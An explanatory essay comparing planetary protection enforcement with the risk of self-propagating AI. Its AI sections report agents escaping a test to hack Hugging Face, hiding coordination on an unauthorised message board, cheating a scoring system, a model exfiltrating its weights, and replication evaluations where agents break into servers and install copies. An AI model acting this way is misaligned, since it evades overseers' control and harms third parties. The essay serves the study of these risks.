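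Japan's Hayabusa2 spacecraft collected material from the asteroid Ryugu and returned it to Earth in December 2020. JAXA, the Japanese space agency, allocated one grain to a British-led team, which scanned it with X-rays in ordinary air and polished one side. The team then saw rods and filaments of carbon-rich material under an electron microscope. *Rapid colonization of a space-returned Ryugu sample by terrestrial microorganisms* (Genge, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) identified them as microbes from Earth.

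The team examined the grain more than once and saw the filaments spread and later die off, so it could be confident that they were living microbes rather than fossils. Genge says in *Japan's priceless asteroid Ryugu sample got 'rapidly colonized' by Earth bacteria* that the changing numbers also suggested the microbes had arrived shortly before the analysis. According to ZME Science, they reached only the outer few thousandths of a millimetre of the grain, and nobody has reported any in other Ryugu samples.

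The grain was contaminated during handling after it reached Earth, despite the team's precautions. If the researchers had examined it only once, they would have found filaments in an asteroid sample and had no growth curve to explain them. Scientists will face the same problem with rocks from Mars, where native life is far more plausible.

### Why a clean record on Mars is weak evidence

Failing to find something is strong evidence of its absence only if the search would probably have found it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that Earth microbes are growing somewhere on Mars. If a thorough survey had a 90% chance of detecting such a colony and found nothing, the probability would fall to about 1%. If the missions flown so far had only a 1% chance of detecting it, the probability would fall only to 9.9%. These figures are invented, but the real situation is much closer to the second case.

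No lander has searched Mars for living organisms since Viking in 1976. Curiosity was built to find out whether its landing site had ever been habitable, and Perseverance looks for traces of ancient life. Planetary protection rules also keep ordinary rovers out of special regions, where microbes from Earth would have the best chance of growing. No mission has tested the ground where Mars 2 or Mars Polar Lander came down.

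There are better reasons to think that contamination has been limited. Fairén and colleagues estimate that the journey and one day of direct Martian sunlight would kill or inactivate 99.999% of even the most radiation-resistant bacteria known from cleanrooms, which would reduce Curiosity's 278,000 spores to about three. But the estimate applies to exposed microbes, and many of a rover's spores are sealed inside its parts or hidden in joints. Conley told WKNO that microbes on the outside of the International Space Station have survived for years when something shielded them from ultraviolet light. The Los Angeles Times reported in 2012 that the microbiologist Andrew Schuerger had found a species able to grow at seven millibars, about the air pressure on Mars.

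Even if scientists confirmed that Mars has no Earth life, it would be hard to tell whether the rules were the reason. If Mars kills almost everything that lands there, it would have stayed clean with dirtier spacecraft too. To show that the precautions made the difference, scientists would need to know how often less careful missions start microbial colonies, and they have no data on that.

A visit to an old crash site would be a fairer test than anything done so far. But the rover would bring its own microbes, so it would have to carry the negative controls that the Surveyor laboratory lacked.

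## Who enforces the rules, and how well they have been followed

There is no public record of any penalty for carrying tardigrades on Beresheet, and COSPAR could not have imposed one. In its 2026 policy, COSPAR writes that everyone operating beyond Earth orbit "must implement controls", but it also calls the policy voluntary and "non-legally binding". The rules become binding only when a government or space agency adopts them. Space agencies have adopted them for their own missions, but the United States has not clearly done so for its companies.

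### From treaty to launch pad

*Towards the Development of a National Planetary Protection Policy* (Locke, Cavanaugh and colleagues, 2019) reports that following COSPAR's policy is the accepted way to comply with Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty, though no international law requires it. Locke and colleagues interviewed more than 50 people in government, industry and research after the White House asked their employer, the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), to review the subject.

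*Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty* (2023) notes that most state space agencies follow the policy. Hedman, Coustenis and colleagues (2026) call it "globally supported" in *The COSPAR Panel on Planetary Protection and the COSPAR Policy*. They sit on the Panel, but its membership supports their claim, since it includes people from the American, European, Chinese, Indian, Japanese and Emirati agencies, as well as Russian scientists.

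| | NASA mission | ESA mission | Private US mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible under the treaty | United States | ESA and its member states | United States |
| What makes COSPAR's policy binding | NASA's internal rules | ESA's project requirements | Nothing explicit |
| Who checks the spacecraft | NASA's planetary protection officer | ESA's planetary protection staff | No designated body |
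| Who can stop the launch | NASA | ESA | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) |

NASA's planetary protection officer works in the agency's safety office, assigns each mission a category in consultation with its managers, and oversees compliance. *Absolute Prioritization of Planetary Protection, Safety, and Avoiding Imperialism* (2019) describes an older NASA rule that also let the officer send staff to watch hardware being cleaned, transported and tested. This oversight is weak because NASA writes the rules, runs the mission and approves the launch. Engineers could open Curiosity's box of drill bits without telling the officer, and in 2026 the Administrator could change the agency's baseline by directive.

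ESA is run by several governments, so Article VI makes both the agency and those member states that have joined the treaty responsible for its missions. ESA writes COSPAR's limits into each project's requirements, and its own specialists check whether the project meets them. It therefore has the same conflict of interest as NASA, although both agencies also want to keep contamination from spoiling their instruments' data.

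### The gap for American companies

NASA does not regulate private spaceflight, but it can attach conditions to its help. Under its older rules, it could give an outside mission hardware, data or money only if the recipient showed that it followed measures generally consistent with COSPAR's, though NASA could waive this condition. When the Breakthrough Foundation, a private body, wanted to develop a mission to Enceladus, its agreement with NASA required it to request a planetary protection category. NASA has since softened the condition. *Regulating Biological Contamination at the Final Frontier* (Harris, 2023) quotes the 2021 version, which calls only for "reasonable efforts" by such recipients.

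A company that needs nothing from NASA still needs a launch licence from the FAA, part of the Department of Transportation. The FAA can refuse one if the launch would endanger public safety, property, national security, foreign policy interests or the country's international obligations. Most of the legal scholars whom Locke and colleagues interviewed thought that companies should have to comply with Article IX, for example when they apply for a licence. At least one expert disagreed, arguing that the treaty binds the government but gives the department no power to refuse a company until Congress passes a law. Congress has also considered a bill that would have excluded COSPAR's guidelines from the international obligations of the United States. The department's legal duty to promote the space industry is a further difficulty.

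The FAA's review of the Tesla Roadster that SpaceX launched in February 2018 shows how little such a review may establish. SpaceX said that the car would not fly past, orbit or land on any celestial body, and therefore needed no planetary protection category. NASA, which advised on the review, complained that it lacked the technical details to check compliance. It analysed the car's path but did not confirm that the car would never encounter another world. It did record that SpaceX had shown some basic consistency with international guidelines, and the launch went ahead.

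The FAA's authority covers launch and re-entry but not clearly what happens in between. Wiener and Hamilton, in *Interplanetary Risk Regulation* (2025), cite the 2024 Polaris Dawn flight, during which private astronauts made a spacewalk. The FAA said it had "no regulatory oversight for the activities" of that mission, mainly because Congress had barred it from regulating the safety of people on board. A robotic Mars mission would raise a different legal question but a similar practical problem. If a company decided after launch to drive its rover into a special region, no American agency would have clear authority to stop it.

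The Federal Communications Commission might have some power to enforce planetary protection rules, since spacecraft need its permission to use radio frequencies. It refused to license Swarm's satellites because it could not conclude that they were in the public interest. Locke and colleagues suggest that it could refuse a poorly cleaned spacecraft on the same grounds, but nobody has tested that idea.

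An American payload can also avoid FAA review by flying on a foreign rocket. The Living Interplanetary Flight Experiment, an American project, put living organisms on Russia's Phobos-Grunt spacecraft, which launched in 2011 for a moon of Mars but never left Earth orbit. A company could even move to a country that interprets the treaty more loosely.

The controls are stronger for missions that return to Earth. A company bringing back Martian soil would need a re-entry licence, which the FAA could refuse on public health grounds. The FAA would probably have to borrow the biological expertise to judge such an application. None of the companies in the IDA interviews objected to meeting the same standard as the government.

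### What operators tell COSPAR

COSPAR asks operators to give the body that authorises their mission a reasoned argument that they will meet the objectives of planetary protection. It also asks them to send COSPAR:

- their planetary protection plan before launch, for review and feedback;
- the procedures and calculations they used, within six months after launch;
- the areas they may have contaminated, within a year of the mission's end.

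The reports should cover the applicable limits on bioburden, organic materials and the chance of impact. COSPAR publishes the reports in an open repository so other mission teams can learn from them.

Operators' reports to COSPAR are poor tools for enforcement because of their timing. A spacecraft takes about seven months to reach Mars, and an operator can meet the deadline for reporting its final calculations when the craft is most of the way there. Only the plan arrives early enough for COSPAR to influence the cleaning, and a plan is not evidence that engineers followed it. Stopping an inadequately cleaned spacecraft is therefore up to the agency or government that controls the launch.

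It is unclear how often operators send these reports. COSPAR's policy gives no compliance rate and sets no consequence for missing a deadline. To calculate a rate, someone would have to list every mission that should have reported and compare that list with the repository. Even a report sent on time can omit things the operator doesn't know. SpaceIL, for example, could not have reported animals that its supplier had hidden.

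### Penalties and consultations

There is no public record of any state or company paying a penalty for breaking planetary protection rules. Swarm's fine was for launching and using unlicensed satellites. Article IX provides no penalties, as Wiener and Hamilton point out, so a government can punish one of its companies only if the company has broken a national law.

Compensation would also be difficult to obtain. A 1972 convention makes states liable for damage caused by their space objects, but defines damage as harm to people or property. Nobody owns the ground on Mars, and the Outer Space Treaty forbids states to claim it. A country whose instruments had picked up another mission's microbes would have a better case, but would have to prove where the microbes came from.

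Conley said in Smithsonian Magazine's *When Humans Begin Colonizing Other Planets, Who Should Be in Charge?* that another country could theoretically sue the US government over a company's failure to comply. Nobody knows how such a case would end. "Until you have a case, you can't decide what to do," she said, adding that by then something would already have gone wrong.

No state appears to have formally invoked the consultation clause in Article IX, over contamination or anything else. In January 2007, China destroyed one of its own weather satellites with a missile without consulting other countries first, leaving thousands of pieces of debris in orbit. Several governments protested, but none formally requested consultations under the treaty.

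The lack of penalties and disputes is weak evidence of good compliance, because there would also be none if nobody could detect or punish a breach. A count of violations would also miss the case of Curiosity's drill bits.

### What the reviews recommended, and what changed

Several reviews between 2018 and 2022 found the same gap in the United States. The National Academies concluded in 2018 that companies had played little part in making planetary protection policy and had no forum where they could discuss it as equals with scientists. NASA had closed its advisory subcommittee on planetary protection in 2017. COSPAR opened some of the Panel's discussions to outsiders in January 2019, but companies still could not vote.

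Locke and colleagues set out three ways for the government to close the gap. An agency could write a regulation, but the agency might need direction from the White House or Congress, and the process might take years. The President could issue a directive more quickly, but the Constitution gives power over commerce to Congress. A law would provide the clearest authority, but Congress would have to pass it and fund the work.

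The government would also have to decide what to require of companies. It could hold them to NASA's full requirements or let them meet the same goals by their own methods. The second option would require a regulator with enough expertise to judge unfamiliar techniques. The government could also write separate rules based directly on Article IX. Those might suit a mining company better, but they could protect science less and leave NASA under a stricter standard than its competitors.

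In 2019, NASA's independent review board called for Congress to give a named agency the power to supervise private missions, as later National Academies committees also did, according to Harris. The board also thought many of the technical requirements were outdated. Industry representatives suggested naming a regulator too, at a 2021 meeting with NASA and the White House. The Academies found that many companies thought the rules were stricter than they were.

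The White House published a national strategy for planetary protection in 2020, and in 2023 it proposed splitting supervision of new kinds of space activity between the Departments of Transportation and Commerce. Harris wrote in 2023 that elected officials were still not paying attention to the subject, and in 2025 Wiener and Hamilton described the choice of department as an open debate.

The response to Beresheet was modest. In 2023, the FAA issued guidance under which it can consider the risks of a payload's activities in space before approving a launch. COSPAR revised its Moon rules in 2021 and now wants a complete inventory of organic materials above a kilogram for missions to polar and permanently shadowed sites. That inventory would not have revealed the tardigrades, because Beresheet was heading elsewhere and a few thousand tardigrades weigh far less than a kilogram.

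Lawmakers have had more time than the reviewers expected. In 2019, Locke and colleagues cited SpaceX's aim of sending people to Mars in 2024. *SpaceX's Starship just turned 10 years old* (Jones, October 2026) reported that Starship had reached orbit but still had to demonstrate major capabilities before it could carry out its full missions to the Moon and Mars. Isaacman's September directive, which Cowing reproduced, mentions possible implications for commercial and private missions, but its orders apply only to NASA. A company planning its own Mars landing can therefore point to a looser NASA baseline, and no regulator is clearly required to hold it to that baseline.

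### Why agencies have complied

Space agencies have mostly followed a policy that nobody can force on them, and there are at least five explanations for this. The explanations lead to different predictions about how companies will behave. This matters for AI because companies build most of the leading models.

| Explanation | Prediction as private missions multiply |
|---|---|
| Scientific self-interest | Companies looking for life comply, but those offering mining, tourism or settlement have less reason to |
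| Peer pressure | Companies comply if lapses become public and cost them partners or customers |
| Few actors | Lapses become more common as operators multiply, whether public or private |
| Low cost | Companies comply on the Moon but resist where they would have to sterilise a whole lander |
| Dependence on agencies | Companies comply for as long as they need an agency's antennas, data or money |

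All five explanations apply to government agencies. They wanted clean data, worked with the same few partners, could usually afford the precautions and relied on one another's equipment, so we cannot tell from their record which reason mattered most.

Conley favoured peer pressure. She told Smithsonian Magazine that it had worked so far because agencies often depend on each other, but that it gets more complicated with organisations that do not share their long-term scientific aims. Her account gives two reasons to comply, reputation and dependence on others, and a company could lose one while keeping the other. Peer pressure also requires someone to notice a lapse, and the world learned of the tardigrades only because Spivack chose to talk about them.

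The number of operators matters because a single careless mission can cause lasting contamination. If each mission had a 2% chance of a serious lapse, independent of the others, the chance of at least one lapse would be 18% over ten missions and 87% over a hundred. The 2% figure is invented, but the total risk would rise with the number of missions even if companies were as careful as NASA.

Estimates of the cost of following the rules vary widely. Locke and colleagues found figures of 3–14% of the budget for Mars missions, including roughly 5% reported for ESA's landers. A company interested in sending an orbiter to Mars expected the rules to add 25–40% to the cost of assembling and testing it. A planetary protection expert thought this estimate might be ill informed, since an orbiter can often comply by limiting its chance of crashing instead of meeting the spore limits. One company said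 it would probably abandon its mission if the rules raised costs dramatically.

Compliance has also been cheap partly because agencies have avoided sites where it would be expensive. Critics told the IDA team that mission planners choose less interesting landing sites to avoid stricter cleaning. A company that wants to mine Martian ice cannot avoid it this way, because it has to go where the ice is.

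In the few private cases, compliance seems to have depended more on whether the organization needed NASA's help and how difficult the rules were to follow than on peer pressure. Breakthrough wanted NASA's help and accepted a condition about its planetary protection category. SpaceX did not need NASA's help to launch a car, and NASA received less information than it wanted. The foundation behind the Lunar Library hid the fact that it was sending animals because it expected a late change to cause problems with the launch. Three cases cannot settle the question, but they suggest that companies will follow the rules less reliably as they acquire their own rockets, antennas and funding.

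Some reasons to comply may remain. NASA is a major customer of the space industry, and Harris notes that it could in theory do business only with companies that follow planetary protection rules. Settlers would also have practical reasons to control microbes, such as keeping them out of a greenhouse that supplies their food, but this would not necessarily protect the ground outside.

### The case for new institutions

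Wiener and Hamilton doubt that national regulators and voluntary guidelines will be enough. Everyone benefits if Mars stays clean, but each operator pays for its own precautions, so each has a reason to leave the effort to others. Very rare disasters are also easy to neglect, because nobody has lived through one. The threat of a lawsuit may not deter an operator if the disaster would also destroy the courts. They also foresee spacecraft travelling between the Moon, Mars and asteroids without ever visiting Earth. Rules about contamination to and from Earth were not written for such trips.

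They call for new institutions that would regulate risks between worlds, weigh the benefits of space travel against its dangers and revise the rules as scientists learn more. They accept that distance makes monitoring difficult and that people living on another planet might resist rules made on Earth.

Experts surveyed for *The Future of Space Activities and Preservation on Mars* (2023) raised political objections to a stronger international authority. Some thought that many countries would refuse oversight by COSPAR or a UN agency, and pointed to the United States' absence from many UN activities. Another said that COSPAR already works, so the motive for a new authority might be political, but added that the system must include private actors.

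Much of the evidence for new institutions concerns a narrower problem, which is how the United States supervises its own companies in space. A treaty already requires it to do so. That requirement was a Cold War compromise between the Soviet Union, which wanted only governments in space, and the United States, which wanted to allow private missions. Congress could meet the requirement by giving one agency clear authority over a mission from launch to disposal, without waiting for a new international body. International rules would still be needed for a company that moved to a more permissive country. The argument that a disaster could destroy the courts applies mainly to dangerous organisms brought to Earth, for which national controls are already stronger.

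### Inspection in port: the ballast water convention

Ships have a similar contamination problem and a much stronger enforcement system. A ship takes in seawater to stay balanced when it is lightly loaded, and pumps it out when it takes on cargo elsewhere. The water can carry larvae, plankton and bacteria across an ocean. Zebra mussels probably reached North America's Great Lakes this way in the 1980s and have since spread far beyond the ports where they arrived.

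The International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, adopted the Ballast Water Management Convention in 2004, and it took effect in September 2017. Like COSPAR's spore limits, its discharge standard allows some living organisms: fewer than 10 per cubic metre if they measure at least 50 micrometres across, and fewer than 10 per millilitre if they measure between 10 and 50. It sets separate limits for cholera bacteria and two groups of microbes that indicate sewage.

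Most large ships must carry a certificate, a management plan and a record of every ballast operation. Port inspectors can check these documents and sample the ballast water. If a ship breaks the rules, the port state can warn, detain or exclude it, and can stop it from discharging water that poses a threat. Member countries must also set penalties severe enough to discourage violations. They may not treat ships from non-member countries more favourably, so an owner gains little by registering a ship there.

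Port inspection works partly because the inspectors protect their own coast. A harbour authority that lets in an invasive mussel may face blocked water pipes for decades. There are no inspectors on Mars, so someone has to check a spacecraft before it leaves, and the launch site is the obvious place. But the country that controls the site usually wants the launch to succeed and suffers no direct harm if Mars is contaminated. Launching states could reduce this conflict of interest by letting one another's inspectors examine the cleaning records and take their own samples before the spacecraft is sealed.

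## What self-propagating AI is, and what tests and incidents show

COSPAR defines a spore by a standard test, so inspectors at a launch site would know what to count. AI has no comparable unit. People use "self-replication" for anything from a copied file to a population of programs that nobody can switch off, so it is easy to mistake evidence of one for evidence of the other.

### Five things to keep apart

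| What happens | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Someone copies a model's weights | Access to the files, storage space and a connection |
| A model moves its own weights out of its developer's control | Access to its own weights, a way past the developer's security and somewhere to put the files |
| A working copy starts on another machine | The weights, enough computing power and the software that makes a model into an agent |
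| A population sustains itself | New working members at least as fast as it loses old ones |
| Behaviour spreads between agents | Contact between agents and a tendency to pick up what others do |

Copying model weights is routine, and anyone can download those of an open model. The files do nothing by themselves, like a dormant spore. A model would have difficulty moving its own weights out only if its developer guards them, and such a model normally has no access to the files.

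Starting a working copy of a model takes powerful hardware as well as the files. Most computers could store Alibaba's open model Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, for example, which has about 119 gigabytes of weights, but could not run it. The model runs on two high-end graphics processors (GPUs), which cost $5–8 an hour to rent.

A self-propagating AI can still die out, because a population lasts only if new members replace the ones it loses. A working copy might run for an hour and stop when the machine's owner notices it, just as a microbe on Mars might divide twice and then freeze. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), uses "rogue replication" to mean a population that outlives its original task and keeps running without anyone's authorisation.

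Behaviour can also spread among agents that are already running. One agent might post a shortcut where others can read it, and the others might start using it. The number of agents stays the same, so a count of running copies would not reveal the change.

### What the replication tests measured

In April 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published RepliBench, a set of 20 evaluations made up of 86 tasks. RepliBench divides replication into four abilities: obtaining resources, getting hold of model weights, installing a model on new computers and staying in operation there.

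Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, report that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of RepliBench's 20 evaluations. The score measures the chance of at least one success in ten attempts. If the attempts are independent, a model that succeeds on about 7% of them would score 50%. RepliBench also scored the abilities separately. A model with a 50% chance at each of four necessary steps would complete all four about 6% of the time, if the steps are independent.

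Scores on the institute's measure of replication ability rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, according to Air and colleagues. The institute saw no model try to replicate spontaneously during its evaluations.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, February 2026), a report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, addresses both whether models can self-replicate and whether they would try. It defines self-replication as putting a complete, working replica on other machines without human supervision. The report covers 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. It adds a replication scenario with limited resources and a persistent threat of termination, to see whether models gather more and more resources or act to keep themselves running.

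In an earlier study by four of the contributors, published in 2025, more than half of the models tried to replicate under operational pressure. In a 2024 experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues, Claude 3 Opus moved its own weights out in 35–80% of trials after training on documents that described plans to retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The rate was 0.5% in the comparison group. These results show that some situations can prompt the behaviour, but not how often such situations arise in ordinary use.

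Air and colleagues at the AI safety group Palisade Research published the first test of the whole sequence in May 2026. An agent had to break into a deliberately vulnerable test server, install a model there and get it to answer requests. Many runs ended early because the agent refused the task.

| Model | Success when it did not refuse | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 6% | 6% |
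| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 33% | 27% |

Only nine months separated the releases of Opus 4 and Opus 4.6. The exact percentages are less certain than the trend. GPT-5.4's 33% comes from only 36 runs, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 50%. Anthropic and OpenAI have released newer models since the test.

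The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they installed a Qwen model instead. Their scores therefore measure the ability to start a working copy of some model on another machine, but don't show that Claude or GPT could get its own weights past its developer's security. The Qwen models did copy themselves, but their weights were already public.

In a longer trial, Qwen3.6-27B started on a machine in Canada and produced working copies in the United States, Finland and India, one after another. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened after the first instruction. The researchers stopped the trial after the third copy.

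Such chains usually failed. In a separate series of tests, the larger Qwen model succeeded in 19% of attempts at the first copy, 9% at the second and 6% at the third, excluding refusals. At those rates, an attempt would pass all three stages about once in 900 tries. But a copy might try again after failing, or make several more copies after succeeding, so this figure is of little use in predicting whether a population would survive.

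### When a population grows

Crawley and Tanaka (2026) took up that question in October in *Ecology of AI Agents*, using the standard ecological idea that a population grows when it gains members faster than it loses them. They count an AI system as a member once it is active and can help add others. A copied file does not count, and a controlling agent with several helpers counts as one member if they act as a single system.

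In the simplest version of the model, every member makes its own attempt to add others in each round:

change in members per round = N × (κ × q − μ)

N is the number of members, κ is the average number of members that a success adds, q is the chance of success, and μ is the share of members lost in a round. The population grows when κ × q is greater than μ, so the critical chance of success is μ ÷ κ.

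Suppose each success adds two members and the population loses 10% of its members each round. The critical chance of success is then 0.10 ÷ 2, or 5%. With a 4% chance, a population of 1,000 would gain 80 members and lose 100 in the first round. With a 6% chance, it would gain 120 and lose 100, and at that rate it would double in about 35 rounds.

Defenders can therefore stop the growth without preventing every success. If they doubled the losses to 20% a round, the critical chance would rise to 10%. They could get the same result by halving the number of members each success adds, for instance by limiting how much computing power a stolen account can rent.

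The replication tests estimate only one of the three numbers, the chance of success, and only against weak targets. Nobody has good figures for the other two outside a laboratory. Comparing Palisade's 33% with the 5% in this example therefore does not show that a population of Qwen models could sustain itself.

### Why a large group might grow when a small one shrinks

In the simple version, the size of the population doesn't affect whether it grows or shrinks, because doubling the number of members doubles both gains and losses. But if members share what they find and divide up the work, a larger group may have a better chance of success, so a large group could grow where a small group of the same agents would shrink.

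Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, after Warder Allee, who found with a colleague in 1932 that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone. With a strong Allee effect, the starting number can determine whether a population grows at all, whereas in the calculation by Sagan and colleagues, starting with a thousand microbes instead of one only meant reaching the same total months sooner.

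Crawley and Tanaka assume that the chance of success, p, rises with the size of the group like this:

p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀) × (N ÷ N₀)^(−β)

N₀ is the size of a tested group, and p₀ is that group's chance of success. The "collaboration gain", β, describes how much extra members help. Setting p equal to the critical chance and solving for N gives the critical population size.

In their example, a group of 16 has a 10% chance of success and the critical chance is 20%. The critical chance would be 20% if a success added two members for each existing one and the population lost 40% per round. The 16 agents would then gain about three members per round on average and lose about six. With a collaboration gain of 0.035, gains would match losses at about 463 members. A developer that tested only 16 agents would see the population shrink and might wrongly conclude that any number was safe.

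The figure of 463 depends heavily on how well large groups work together. Crawley and Tanaka tried other possibilities with the remaining numbers unchanged.

| As the group gets larger, its useful work | The population grows |
|---|---|
| Rises in proportion | Above about 463 members |
| Rises more slowly | Above about 1,714 |
| Levels off | Above about 550, but with a slightly lower collaboration gain it never grows |
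| Rises and then falls | Only between about 761 and 2,610 |

An even more important assumption is that a joint success adds new members in proportion to the size of the group. If each joint success instead added just two members, a population that lost 10% of its members each round could never grow beyond 20, even if every attempt succeeded.

The model also holds the share of losses constant and sets no limit on computing power. But a population might become easier to notice as it grew, which would increase its share of losses. It would also use up the easiest targets first. Either effect could raise the critical size or remove it.

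Evidence on the collaboration gain is thin. Crawley and Tanaka fitted their curve to OpenAI's published results for groups of 1, 4 and 16 agents on a software security test. They estimated a gain between 0.025 and 0.069, depending on how much computation each agent used. With those values, the critical size in the example falls from about 1,800 to about 90. Each fit uses only three data points, and the test did not involve adding members to a population.

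Crawley and Tanaka point out that OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical problem, while its published security results cover at most 16 agents. They want developers to increase the size of test groups gradually and measure how ability changes. They do not claim that any existing population is near a threshold.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* calls it the most severe activity of this kind that OpenAI has found from its models. The incident's timeline shows how long a developer can take to notice and stop agents on its own computers.

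| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw agents using the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff let the evaluation continue |
| 7–13 July | The period that OpenAI treats as the incident |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an attack |
| 19 July | A new alert led OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI found evidence that its agents were involved |
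| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed this publicly |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI shut down the related models |

OpenAI connected its agents with an attack about eight weeks after the first warning and 23 days after the June alert. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) quotes the company's admission that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) highlights the decision in June to keep the evaluation running.

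*OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces a New York Times report that two employees had told executives months earlier that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move quickly so the models could come out on time. OpenAI's leaders had therefore heard the concern, whereas the official responsible in the case of Curiosity's drill bits was not told in time.

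The first attempt to contain the agents failed. They had been communicating through an unauthorised message board, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts that the board was wiped and then rebuilt. The attack on Hugging Face came after that.

Even the final shutdown was incomplete at first. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, staff had reported by 23 July that everything using the related group of models was off. They then found another version that had been receiving little traffic and shut it down on 29 July. OpenAI owned the computers and knew what it was looking for, so an outside authority searching other people's machines would probably do worse.

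Booth (2026) notes in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that the immediate harm was limited. Sabin reports that Anthropic and Meta said in the following weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during testing.

The agents did not replicate. OpenAI had started them for its own evaluations, and the number taking part depended on how many it ran. Crawley and Tanaka class the incident as recruitment because they count an existing AI system that joins the effort as a new member. That is a reasonable use of their definition, but there would have been no new recruits once OpenAI stopped its tests. The incident is better evidence about detection and about how agents influence one another.

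### Behaviour that spreads without copies

Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent a total of six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) covers 26 June to 13 July. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt writes that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments were involved in the last week of that period. Within four hours, agents had developed a way to cheat that worked across the whole test. They then worked together for days to get the scoring system to accept it.

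Investigators cannot easily tell afterward how much each agent learned from the others, because 1,200 similar agents might have found the same trick independently. Controlled experiments give clearer evidence of influence.

Reid and colleagues cite a study in which a single persuasive, hostile agent joined a group debate. The group's accuracy fell by 10 to 40 percentage points, and more than 30% of its members moved to a false answer. In another study, agents with no central control all came to adopt the same conventions.

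Spreading a wrong answer in a debate is very different from taking over computers. But if cheating can spread between agents in the same way, it would be unsafe to test one agent and approve a thousand like it. Behaviour can also spread without new computing power, so the shortage of suitable machines that limits replication would not limit the spread of behaviour.

Reid and colleagues also describe routes between agents that have no direct contact. For example, a faulty tool in a public directory can affect every agent that uses it, and a false reputation score can mislead every agent that trusts it.

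### No known population outside tests

Nobody has publicly reported a self-sustaining population of AI systems outside a test. Crawley and Tanaka present their account as a prediction made before anyone had observed such growth. Large groups of agents exist, but people start and pay for them. According to Reid and colleagues, Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had more than 1.5 million registered agents, which security researchers traced to only about 17,000 people. A large number of accounts can therefore come from relatively few owners, without the agents multiplying on their own.

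This absence is better evidence than the absence of known Earth life on Mars, because computers have owners who may notice a slow machine or a large bill, whereas no one is looking at most of the Martian ground. It still isn't conclusive. Criminals already mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers, and their programs can run for some time before anyone finds them, as a small population of agents might.

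Several security specialists doubt that the Palisade results would hold on real networks. "They are testing in environments that are like soft jelly in many cases," Jamieson O'Reilly told The Guardian, as quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*. O'Reilly thought the research valuable but expected a much less frightening result on a company network with even moderate monitoring. The test servers had no such defences, and each had a single, simple weakness.

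According to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, copying a large model means moving hundreds of gigabytes, which would probably attract attention on a monitored network. Watkins, one of the article's experts, said a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos needs too many resources to feasibly replicate itself for now. Watkins was more worried about human attackers using AI.

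Air and colleagues accept most of these limits. They gave their agents the name of the target, while an agent on the open internet would have to find a vulnerable server with suitable GPUs, which few internet-connected servers have. Air and colleagues think this search is probably the main obstacle to replication outside the laboratory.

The objection about size is strong for the largest models but weaker for small ones. Qwen3.6-27B needed only one GPU and did as well as GPT-5.4 in runs where neither refused. Air and colleagues expect capable models to keep getting smaller and suitable machines to become more common. Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, told The Guardian that we are rapidly approaching a point where nobody could shut down an AI system that had copied itself to thousands of computers. The tests do not show how near that point is, because they did not measure how fast defenders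 would find the copies.

Self-propagation is also a risk with the human attackers who concern Watkins. A criminal could release an agent on purpose and let it copy itself, as people have long done with computer worms. The agent would not need any tendency to replicate on its own, so the lack of spontaneous attempts in UK AISI's evaluations is not evidence against this risk. The attacker might also lose control of the agent, and arresting the attacker would not stop the copies.

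## Places where an AI system could not be watched or stopped

Whether anyone could deal with the copies of a released agent depends on where they are running. People may be unable to observe a system (know where it is and what it is doing), trace it to an owner, or stop it in time, and any one of these can fail without the others. A hosting company might notice a strange program on a rented server and switch it off even though it could not find out who paid for it. A satellite operator locked out of its own spacecraft would know where it was and who owned it, but could not shut it down.

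| Place | Can people observe it? | Can they trace it? | Can they stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private or hijacked computers | Only if an owner or hosting company notices | Often not | One copy easily, a scattered population perhaps not |
| Earth orbit | The satellite, yes; its software, only through the operator | The satellite, yes; a hijacker, perhaps not | Yes, unless the operator loses control |
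| The Moon and Mars | Mostly through the machine's own signals | Yes, for anything launched from Earth | Yes, after a delay, if the machine still obeys |
| Self-replicating probes | Hardly at all once they leave the solar system | The first probe, yes; its descendants, less clearly | Only with a mechanism installed before launch |

### Private and hijacked computers

A developer cannot recall openly released weights. Every copy is identical, so the files do not show who downloaded them or who started a particular agent.

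Outsiders see almost no sign of an agent running on a private computer with no internet connection, but that agent can't spread. Spreading leaves traces such as network traffic and bills, though a hosting company may still not recognize the activity as an AI agent, because a busy GPU could be running almost any program.

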